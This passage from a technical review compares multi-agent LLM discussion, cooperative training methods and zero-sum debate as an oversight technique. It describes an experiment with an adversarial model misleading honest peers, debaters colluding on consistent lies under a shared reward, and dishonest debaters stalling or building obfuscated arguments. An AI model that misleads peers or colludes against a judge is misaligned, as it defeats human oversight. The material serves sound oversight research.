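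GPT-4o graded the reasoning in 500 correctly answered discussions per team, and the results were mixed. Mistral's score on BBH rose from 53.8% before training to 81.8% after one cycle. Llama-3's score on the same benchmark fell from 61.0% to 57.5% after one cycle and 51.9% after two, even though its final answers had improved. The first drop is well within the margin of error, and the second is only just large enough to suggest a real decline.

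Sampling only the discussions that ended in a correct answer also makes the reasoning scores hard to compare. A team that gets more questions right has probably solved some harder ones, and its reasoning on those may be weaker. The reverse may have happened with Gemma-2 on MMLU, where the reasoning score rose from 80.0% to 84.3% after one cycle while accuracy fell by almost seven points.

### Untrained discussion against a simple vote

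ACC-Collab's advantage over untrained discussion is more impressive if untrained discussion is a strong baseline. Du and colleagues found that untrained discussion beat majority voting on arithmetic and roughly matched it on word problems. Most later comparisons are less favourable to discussion, especially when both methods use the same amount of computing.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after debate, testing three debate formats and three lengths. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without debate averaged 76.9%, the best version of debate 73.8%, and a single copy about 72%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and about 62%. Voting without debate also takes less computation, because a debate starts by collecting the same five answers.

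Much of the gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where Qwen's early vote scored 99% and the version of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with debate, although Llama's vote is still about two points ahead. Choi and colleagues therefore have better evidence that debate isn't worth the extra computation than that it makes answers worse.

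An early vote uses less computing than a debate, so a fairer test lets the voters write as much as the debaters. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran this test on 23 open models, comparing a three-round debate among three copies of a model to a vote among nine independent answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, debate scored 84.4%, voting 84.8% and a single copy 80.4%. The debaters wrote about as much text as the voters but used 3.4 times as many tokens (words or word fragments) in total, because they reread one another's answers.

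Ferreira and colleagues also found that some debates had grown longer than the models could take in at once, which made debate look worse than it was. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to roughly level. Other experiments in which debate came out behind may have had the same problem.

Debate can also lose to a single model that thinks for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. On questions that require linking several facts, the single model averaged 41.8% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and debate averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single model averaged 42.6% and debate 42.0%. Debate was ahead at a limit of 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. It also did well with one of the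 stronger models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scoring 47.0% on one benchmark at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single model.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, combined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. On average, the systems scored 4.2 points below baselines that could draw several answers or had a matched budget. Of 123 results in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, 53 lost that advantage when the single model could answer repeatedly and vote. The paper also reports a new experiment in which debate scored 1.5 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

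Debate can change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. On 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that debate and solitary reflection both reached 77.35% accuracy. Compared with reflection, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, again with many gains and losses cancelling out.

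### Why talking may add so little

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five copies starts out 60% confident in the right one. The model represents each copy's confidence as an urn with, for example, six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each copy answers by drawing a ball from its urn, then adds a matching ball for every answer it reads, including its own.

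On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn ends up with nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. A particular debate could move the share anywhere from 40%, if all five answers are wrong, to 73%, if all five are right. A quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that a debater's confidence in the right answer is a martingale whenever the copies it listens to are, on average, as confident in that answer as it is.

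Voting does better because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If each of five copies is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, the majority is right slightly less often after one round of debate, 67.5% of the time, because seeing the same five answers shifted every copy in the same direction.

The model leaves out the arguments, however. Its copies respond to how many others chose an answer, regardless of the reasons they gave. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a different model that allows debate to favour the truth. Let u be the chance that a wrong copy becomes right in a round, and v the chance that a right copy becomes wrong. If these stay constant, a round raises the average copy's accuracy only when that accuracy is below

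u / (u + v)

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates for untrained models on difficult arithmetic. Qwen's copies corrected wrong answers 18.8% of the time and abandoned right ones 6.9% of the time, so by this formula debate should help them until their accuracy reaches about 73%. Ministral-3-8B's copies corrected wrong answers 10.7% of the time and abandoned right ones 70% of the time, which puts their limit at 13%. Debate can also improve the average copy without improving the vote. Qwen's copies corrected more answers than they spoiled, but their vote was still less accurate than that of copies revising alone.

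Cooperative training is meant to improve these rates. Choi and colleagues showed how much better rates could help by using the labels during the debate to stop any copy from abandoning a right answer. Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 83.6%, well above the early vote. This method can't be used on questions without labels. Their substitutes that don't need labels, such as having a copy keep its answer if it agrees with the majority, improved debate but left it slightly below the early vote. ACC-Collab uses the labels only in training. The martingale theorem doesn't rule out a gain from this training, because a trained actor may respond to something better than a count of answers.

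There is also an argument from information theory, made by Tran and Kiela and by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. If every copy reads the same question, their messages can't add information about the answer beyond what the question provides, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from reading them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that real models are not perfect reasoners and may benefit from another attempt, so the argument doesn't prove that voting must do better. It does suggest that benefits are more likely where the participants have different information, or where one model struggles to use the information it has. Tran and Kiela found some support for the second possibility. When they replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of models passing messages did better than a single model.

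When tokens are limited, reading other models' messages also leaves fewer for reasoning. Suppose a model has 2,000 tokens for reading and writing, the question takes 200, and each message takes 300. A model working alone has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning, while one of five debaters must read four messages, which leaves 600. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debate with voting under such limits. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, but the difference nearly disappeared when the limit was high.

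A critic can be worth the extra computation when it has something definite to check. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), one model looked for errors in tables of data and a critic checked each claim against the table. Together they scored 0.465 on F1, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors found. A single model scored 0.191, and a vote among five attempts scored 0.176. The debate used about six times as many tokens as the single model, but the vote's low score suggests that repeated attempts alone wouldn't have closed the gap. ACC-Collab also produced large gains for all three models on BoolQ, where the critic has a passage to check, though most of the gains came from training the actor.

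### Comparisons still missing

ACC-Collab's baselines don't include a vote among independent answers from the trained actor. If a vote among five such answers did as well as five rounds with the critic, most of the benefit would come from training the actor and sampling it repeatedly. The evidence on untrained models makes this plausible but is inconclusive, because those models weren't trained to use criticism.

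Estornell and colleagues also trained and tested each team on the same benchmark. The test questions were new, but their format and subject matter were familiar. A critic might have learned what mistakes Llama-3 tends to make on BoolQ without learning much about criticism in general. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the teams would do in unfamiliar domains. They also don't know whether the gains would carry over to models with more than 8 billion parameters. A stronger actor may make better use of advice, as Kim and colleagues found, but it may also leave fewer mistakes for a critic to correct. The results don't cover tasks without an answer key.

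None of these experiments compares cooperative training with the zero-sum debate of Irving and colleagues. DebateTune trains models to argue persuasively, and its average accuracy was about the same as that of four untrained copies. This result can't substitute for a test of zero-sum debate, because the models discussed a question and gave a final answer with no judge to persuade. Models that argue well before a judge may be no better at answering the question themselves.

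## How else can cooperating models be trained?

Suppose the actor in the gem problem gives 595 as its final answer and both models get a point. They get the same reward whether the critic found the mistake with the emeralds or wrote something useless while the actor redid the sum. Credit assignment means working out which model, and which of its messages, earned the reward. To do this, ACC-Collab estimates how a discussion would end if it continued from each message. Other methods divide the credit differently, and one avoids the problem by training a single model.

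### Crediting a comment by the answer that follows

*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) trains an actor and a critic with a method called DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming). It treats their exchange as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a sequence of choices, in which the state is the question and the latest messages, and the action is the next message. The pair gets a point each time the actor gives an answer that matches the label, whereas ACC-Collab counts only the last answer.

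The value of a message m in a state s is then

Q(s, m) = E[ number of correct answers from this turn on, given s and m ]

In its ideal form, DPSDP trains the last turn first, where an answer's value depends only on whether it is correct. It then trains the turn before, taking into account how the trained model will play the last turn, and so on back to the first turn. This order could help with the problem of a critic writing empty comments because the actor ignores them. The actor learns to use comments before the critic learns to write them, so training rewards better comments, provided the untrained critic occasionally writes a good one for the actor to learn from.

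Yuan and Xie's guarantee for the ideal method depends on that proviso. If J is the expected number of points and H the number of turns, they prove that

J(best pair) − J(trained pair) = O( H √(C₁ C₂ ε) )

Here ε is the error in learning the values. C₁ measures how much more likely the best pair is than the untrained pair to reach some state, and C₂ is a similar ratio for messages. If the untrained models almost never produce a useful exchange, these ratios are very large and the guarantee is weak.

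Yuan and Xie ran a simpler version. Training discussions have only three messages: an answer, a comment and a revision. For each message, the model writes eight alternatives, and the method picks at most one pair of better and worse messages for DPO. It scores answers and revisions by whether they are correct, and comments by whether the untrained actor's next revision is correct. The critic therefore no longer trains with an actor that has learned to use its comments. Yuan and Xie partly make up for this by first training both models to imitate feedback and revisions from a more capable model. Without that stage, DPSDP improved the models less.

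With Ministral-8B, the trained actor's first answer was right on 58.2% of MATH 500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Taking a vote over that answer and four revisions raised accuracy to 63.2%, compared with 59.2% for a vote over five independent first answers from the same actor. The ACC-Collab experiments did not include this comparison. The difference was similar with Llama-3.1-8B, at 58.4% with revisions and 55.2% with independent answers. On easier grade-school problems, the two kinds of vote were within 0.2 points of each other.

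This is some of the better evidence that trained discussion has benefits beyond those of repeated sampling, but the margin may be inflated. Yuan and Xie count a question as wrong unless at least three of the five answers are right. In an ordinary vote, two right answers can beat three different wrong ones, and independent attempts are more likely to give different wrong answers. That may be why Llama's vote over independent answers was slightly below the 55.8% accuracy of a single first answer. The discussion also requires four comments that the independent vote doesn't.

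The main idea DPSDP shares with ACC-Collab is comparing alternatives at the same point in a discussion, but this made only a modest difference. When Yuan and Xie instead built training pairs from separate whole discussions, Ministral's score on MATH 500 fell from 63.2% to 61.6%, while its score on the grade-school problems rose slightly.

They also replaced the critic with one that only estimates the probability that an answer is right. The actor receives a message that its answer seems correct or may contain an error, with no explanation. Voting raised this actor's accuracy on MATH 500 from 59.2% to 62.0%, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 for written criticism. On the grade-school problems, this actor did better than the pair with written criticism. A good part of a critic's benefit may therefore come from indicating when the actor should try again.

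### One score for the whole team

A developer can also leave the shared reward undivided and rely on many samples to sort out who deserves it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach because designing a separate reward for each model is complicated. Their method, MAGRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a model write several replies to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In MAGRPO, the team produces K joint replies. If the k-th joint reply leads to a total reward of Gₖ, every model's part in it gets the score

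Aₖ = Gₖ − (G₁ + … + G_K) / K

Suppose one model writes a helper function, another writes the main function, and they produce four programs. Two pass the tests and earn 1, and two fail and earn 0. Subtracting the average reward gives the passing programs a score of +0.5 each and the failing ones −0.5 each. Even if all four helpers were fine and the main function caused both failures, training pushes the first model away from two good helpers and equally hard towards the other two. These effects should cancel out over many programs, but until then they add noise to the first model's training.

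In a follow-up, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, prove that sampling of this kind gives the right direction on average, and also work out its cost. Each joint reply leads to a different next turn, which needs K new samples of its own. With n models and H turns, one training episode requires

nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

calls to a model. Two models with four samples need 40 calls for two turns and 680 for four turns. For their four-turn tasks, Liu and colleagues reduced K to two, which brings the number down to 60 but makes the average less reliable.

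Their alternative is to train a "critic" in the usual reinforcement learning sense, a value estimator that predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. It outputs a number rather than criticism, the other models never read that number, and developers can discard the critic after training. "Actor-critic" in a paper's title therefore often means a model and its value estimator, but in ACC-Collab and DPSDP the critic takes part in the discussion.

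Let V be the estimated value of a situation, r the reward for a turn, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. The score for the turn is

r + γ V(next situation) − V(current situation)

A turn gets a positive score if the outcome was better than predicted. CoLLM-CC uses one central estimator that sees every model's history, while CoLLM-DC gives each model its own estimator, which sees only that model's history. The results below are for summaries written by two models, programs divided into a helper and a main function, and words built from blocks in Minecraft.

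| Task and measure | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (score out of 100) | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Programs (% of tests passed) | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building (% overlap with target) | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |

The value estimate makes little difference for summaries. For programs, the central estimator mainly shortens training, which settled after about 2,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO. In the four-turn building task, it also gives a much better result. Separate estimators do badly on the harder tasks because each has to predict rewards that depend on a partner it doesn't observe and that keeps changing during training.

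CoLLM-CC still gives both models the same score for a turn, so the score can show that the second turn went well but not which model was responsible. This matters more for CoLLM-CC's models, which write at the same time, than for an actor and a critic that take turns.

The summary task also shows that a shared reward need not measure correctness. Its score combines the relative length of the two parts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the frequency of transition words. An inaccurate summary could score well, so a score of 95 is evidence that training succeeded but only weak evidence that the summaries are good. The programming reward comes from running tests, so it is harder to earn without doing the task.

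*MAS-OPD* (2026) also points out that in discussions with several turns, the replies in a group may answer different prompts because the earlier messages differed. A reply can then look good only because its prompt was easier. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups replies by agent and turn before comparing them. It reports average gains of 3.87 to 7.62% on coding and 9.0 to 17.93% on maths, and accuracy of 96.0 to 99.5% on planning tasks where a single trained model scored 14 to 47%.

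Some methods try to divide the reward between models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes one that uses Shapley values from game theory. A participant's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. If an actor alone is right 60% of the time, a critic alone can't answer, and together they are right 80% of the time, the actor contributes 60 points if it joins first and 80 if it joins second. Its share is 70 points and the critic's is 10. This splits the credit exactly, but the developer has to measure how partial teams perform, and the number of partial teams doubles with each added member. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method, in which a separate language model reads the record of an episode and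 scores each participant at every step. This takes less computation but makes training depend on that model's judgement.

MAPoRL rewards the discussion more directly. Several models answer a question independently, then discuss it over multiple turns. A verifier, a model that scores the correctness of answers, supplies the main reward, and MAPoRL adds incentives for correcting an answer and for persuading others. The incentive for persuasion gives a model that is already right a reason to help a partner that is wrong, which a reward for its own accuracy alone would not. This incentive needs to depend on whether the partner ends up right. Otherwise it would reward models for winning arguments, as zero-sum debate does, but without an opponent to expose bad ones. The verifier can also make mistakes, so a model could be rewarded for persuading its partner to accept a wrong answer that the verifier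 scores as correct.

### Training one model on its own disagreements

A developer can reward each answer separately, which avoids dividing a shared reward. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play every participant in a discussion. Its method, SDRL (self-debate reinforcement learning), has the model answer a maths question eight times, then shows it two of those answers and has it answer again, up to eight times. Every answer in either round earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

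SDRL can pick the pair at random, or it can take one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common. Choosing by frequency guarantees a disagreement and generally worked better. SDRL shuffles the order of the two responses, because otherwise the model could learn to favour the position where the more common answer appears instead of comparing the arguments.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B trained only to answer alone scored 54.2% in a vote and 53.6% after one round of discussion, averaged over four maths benchmarks. With SDRL training, the scores were 56.7% and 61.6%. About 2.5 points of the eight-point improvement in the post-discussion score were therefore present before the discussion, and the rest came from the discussion. However, two of the benchmarks, both from the AIME competition, have only thirty questions each and count for half the average.

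Discussion doesn't always help, even after SDRL. For the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH 500, it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9% after SDRL, compared with a drop of 3.8 points without SDRL. A larger vote can also do better than a discussion. When Qwen3-8B answered up to 32 times after SDRL, without any discussion, its votes averaged 65.0% accuracy. Voting this way takes about three times as many answers as five copies discussing for one round, but it doesn't require the model to read other answers.

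Liu and colleagues explain the gain by extending the urn model of Choi and colleagues. In that model, a copy adds a ball for every answer it reads, and its expected confidence in the right answer stays the same. In the new version, the copy also adds balls that represent its own assessment of the arguments. Let p be its current confidence, S the number of balls in the urn and C the number it adds. If its assessment adds δ more right balls on average than its current confidence would predict, then

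E[new p] = p + δ / (S + C)

If an urn holds six right balls and four wrong ones, p is 60%. The copy reads five answers, three of them right on average, and adds a ball for each. It then adds five more balls for its own assessment. Three of those would be right if the assessment only repeated its existing confidence. If four are right, δ is 1 and expected confidence rises to 13 out of 20, or 65%.

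The benefit shrinks with each round because the urn keeps filling up. The copies also become more alike as they read the same messages, which makes their vote less useful. In SDRL's experiments, accuracy on most benchmarks rose in the early rounds and then fell. The formula doesn't show that training makes δ positive, so experiments have to test that. The accuracy figures fit this explanation well, and Liu and colleagues also measured δ itself.

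SDRL doesn't reward a first answer for helping the second, as a shared reward would, so a wrong attempt that contains the crucial step scores the same as a useless one. The model learns to read other answers critically but not to write criticism that a partner can use.

### Changing partners

An actor and a critic that train together may come to rely on each other's habits. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to free-riding, or leaving the effort to a partner. In one example, two players each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. The table gives one player's payoff.

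| | Partner works | Partner doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Player works | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Player doesn't work | 1 | 0 |

Two models trained together can settle into an equilibrium in which one does the work and the other doesn't. The problem appears only when the developer mixes models from different pairs. Two models that both learned to work will do some unnecessary work, while two that both learned to rely on a partner will get no reward.

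Qu and colleagues found this pattern in a simple cooking game after training with IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), a common method in which each player improves its own behaviour while the others do the same. The game penalised movement, and one player in each pair always learned to avoid the penalty. New pairings did much worse on average than the original ones. In Tag, a game in which two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, chasers also learned to rely on their partners. They did well together, but their scores fell sharply with a new partner or a new runner.

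Their alternative, SRPO (strategically risk-averse policy optimisation), trains each player with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the player's score while staying close to how the real partner behaves. The player chooses its strategy to maximise

min over q of [ U(own strategy, q) + (1/τ) × KL(q, partner) ]

U is the player's expected payoff, q is the adversary's strategy, and KL measures how far q departs from the real partner's strategy. A larger τ lets the adversary depart further. In the table above, free-riding has a higher payoff than working only if the partner works more than 60% of the time. Once the adversary can push that rate below 60%, working has the higher payoff. Qu and colleagues prove that, for a class of two-player games, a large enough τ rules out equilibria with more than a given amount of free-riding.

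In the cooking game, SRPO removed the free-riding and raised scores even for the original pairs. In Tag, the original pairs scored slightly lower with SRPO than with IPPO, but the SRPO agents' scores barely fell when they played with new partners. Whether preparing for a worse partner lowers scores with the original one therefore depends on the game.

Qu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which pairs of language models discussed grade-school maths problems for three rounds. They paired models of different sizes and counted an answer as correct only if both models got it right. The pair with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters gained the most from SRPO, scoring 84.8%, compared with 71.1% after IPPO. The smallest gain was from 60.5% to 62.2%. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model was instead paired with an untrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its own accuracy was 67.1% after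 SRPO and 58.7% after IPPO.

These results favour SRPO but don't include the accuracy of the original pairs, so they can't show how much accuracy the language models lost by changing partners. ACC-Collab provides a little evidence on that. Its trained Llama-3 actor lost only two points on BoolQ when an untrained critic replaced its usual partner, but that critic was a copy of the same base model, so this was an easy test of working with an unfamiliar partner.

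### One unreliable participant

A new partner may also work against the group. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had groups of three off-the-shelf models discuss the harder problems from MATH 500 for five rounds. With three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, the final answers were right 42% of the time. Replacing one Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy to 71%. When the replacement tried to mislead the others, the honest members' accuracy fell to 22%.

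The fall from 42% to 22% is a better measure of the damage than the gap between 71% and 22%. The 71% probably includes the newcomer's own answers, and gpt-oss-120b may be better at these problems, so influence may not explain the whole gap.

Nilayam and colleagues also looked at questions that every honest member answered correctly at first. In a group of three honest Llamas, at least one member ended up wrong on 13.6% of these questions. The figure rose to 30.8% when one of the three Llamas was adversarial, but fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas. An adversarial copy had much less effect on groups of GPT-4.1, where the figure was 9.1% with the adversary and 8.7% without it. An honest gpt-oss-120b reduced the 9.1% to 5.4%.

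Because these models had no cooperative training, the experiment can't show whether such training would make a group easier or harder to mislead. ACC-Collab's actor learns to work with a critic that is trained to help, so it sees bad advice only when the critic makes a mistake. SDRL's model gets more practice at rejecting wrong answers, but these are all its own mistakes rather than attempts to mislead it. SRPO's adversary is the closest to a hostile partner, although the penalty for departing from the real partner's behaviour limits how hostile it can be.

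## Why should a zero-sum debate favour the truth?

Irving and colleagues' zero-sum debate has no answer key, so the main check on each model is an opponent that gains by exposing its mistakes.

In a debate, both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and may be told to pick whichever model said the most useful true thing. Training is zero-sum, so the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

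The case for zero-sum debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Where it holds, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so they hope the game has an honest equilibrium. They also hope that self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself, will find this equilibrium and stay there. But two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and a liar would then win for a while.

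### One line of argument

In their holiday example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, propose Alaska and Bali respectively. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

A debate about whether to holiday in Bali or Alaska may never mention Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The full case for a destination is a tree containing every point, every reply to it and every reply to those, and a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters choose their best point at each turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess the moves of two Go professionals can still learn which is probably stronger by watching one game.

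This is why Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through. Hawaii may be better than both earlier proposals, but Bob only had to show that Alaska wasn't the best answer, and Alice concedes this by switching. If she could change answers freely, Bob would have to refute a new one at every turn, and short debates would settle much less.

The rule also applies the reward to the opening answer, which is the part the developer wants. After training, a model can answer without a debate, because training has favoured opening answers that hold up in one. It could still simulate a debate to improve its answer.

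### From a checkable answer to a long debate

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question and the debate and accepts or rejects Alice's claim. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

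A judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice can send the judge one message, the judge can solve the problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that is easy to check. For example, finding out whether 8,633 has a factor other than 1 and itself takes some work, but if Alice says "89", the judge can check her answer with one division.

Now suppose Bob can reply. Alice wins if she has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob says next. "Alaska is the best destination" is such a claim if the judge can compare any two places. Alice doesn't need to make every comparison, because Bob will choose the one that damages her case most. Each further pair of messages adds another "there is" and another "for every".

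| Messages | Alice can win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question q | P |
| One | there is an x such that H accepts (q, x) | NP |
| Two | there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, and so on, H accepts | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, a fast judge can reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The result suggests that strong debaters can be usefully trained to answer questions that a weak judge couldn't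 answer alone.

Their example is counting the primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half to dispute. She then does the same for that half, and they continue until they reach a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | True counts | Bob disputes |
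|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is too. If she had given the true total of six, every later count could also have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

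A range of sixteen numbers takes four halvings to narrow to one number, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes only a hundred. The judge does some addition and tests whether one number is prime, even though nobody could list all the primes in the larger range.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose a calculation consists of about a million elementary steps, each combining two bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he considers wrong. The judge reads only 23 bits: the 20 that identify the step, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. The theorem still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

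### What the opponent contributes

The phrase "for every reply" depends on Bob's reward. He searches for the reply most likely to make the judge reject Alice's claim because he gets paid when the judge does. If the developer instead pays both models when the judge accepts the claim, Bob will look for a reply that helps Alice. The condition for winning with two messages changes from

there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)

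to

there is an x and there is a y such that H accepts (q, x, y)

Together, x and y form one longer witness. Adding rounds doesn't change this, because a polynomial number of short messages is still short enough for the judge to check. The models can get a claim accepted only if some transcript satisfies the judge, so the guarantee drops from PSPACE to NP. This follows from the formulas above, but Irving and colleagues don't state it as a theorem. They do warn that if a developer rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, the two could agree on consistent lies.

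In the prime-counting game, if Bob shared Alice's reward, he would dispute 1–8, where her count of four is correct. He could then steer the judge to 5, which is prime. The judge would accept the wrong total of seven, and both models would be rewarded.

The derivation applies when a verdict, rather than a label, sets the reward. If the developer knows that the total is six, Alice and Bob get no shared reward for answering seven, so Bob gains by helping Alice correct it. ACC-Collab's training relies on labels, so it doesn't have this problem.

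The argument also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure and asks no random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) discusses a 1992 theorem that a judge who can ask a single untrusted model random questions can check any claim in PSPACE. Two models that share a reward and read each other's messages are effectively one such model, so random questions could restore the lost power without the models having to oppose each other.

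That theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. It doesn't apply to problems that depend on human judgement, because nobody can write down the rule by which a person decides, for example, whether a contract is fair. Researchers can only ask the person questions and record the answers, which makes human judgement a "black box". Irving's result still holds with a black box, so a second, opposed model helps most with these problems.

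Some problems don't need an opponent. Chen and colleagues give methods for checking a single model when a small share of wrong human answers wouldn't change its conclusion. For example, if errors in up to 5% of the answers can't change the conclusion, the judge can check a random sample. In one version, the number of human answers to check is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20, whether the full calculation uses a thousand or a million. But if a single wrong answer could change the conclusion, a random sample would probably miss that answer.

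### Debating over a few pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to test the idea in conversation, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other committed to a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, four or six in total, and the judge decided which of the two digits was more likely.

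The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels without a debate. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These comparisons aren't quite like for like, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate and between two with it, but an image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. In a variation, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's favourite among all ten was wrong. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than the judge did alone. The drop shows how much an honest debater gains when its opponent can't change its answer.

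The rules made some lies easier than others. The liar was particularly good at passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. An honest debater could have refuted the 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow black pixels.

The experiment tests only part of the central claim. The debaters could select misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, so the debaters didn't learn to debate. In later experiments, language models debated in front of weaker judges.

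*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a mathematical version of the pixel game, in which debaters reveal true facts one at a time. If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal them all, but if the answer depends on N + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the question is whether all ten locks in a building are closed, and the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be open or closed. The honest debater has five turns and shows five closed locks. The judge then gives the true answer a probability of only 1 in 32, and the other debater can use its turns to discuss something irrelevant, such as the carpets. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an apparent problem that takes several statements to explain away.

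This failure happens because the debaters can only reveal facts. If the honest debater could claim that all ten locks were closed, its opponent would have to name an open one to refute it, and couldn't. Alice's subtotals in the prime-counting game are claims of this kind, which is why a hundred rounds can settle a question about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Kovařík and Carey also consider such commitments critical to debate's success.

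### Flaws that neither debater can find

The prime-counting game works only if Bob knows which half of the range has the false count. If he had to guess each time, he would find Alice's false prime in the small example only 1 time in 16. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, he would have almost no chance. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming he has unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates between people, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake.

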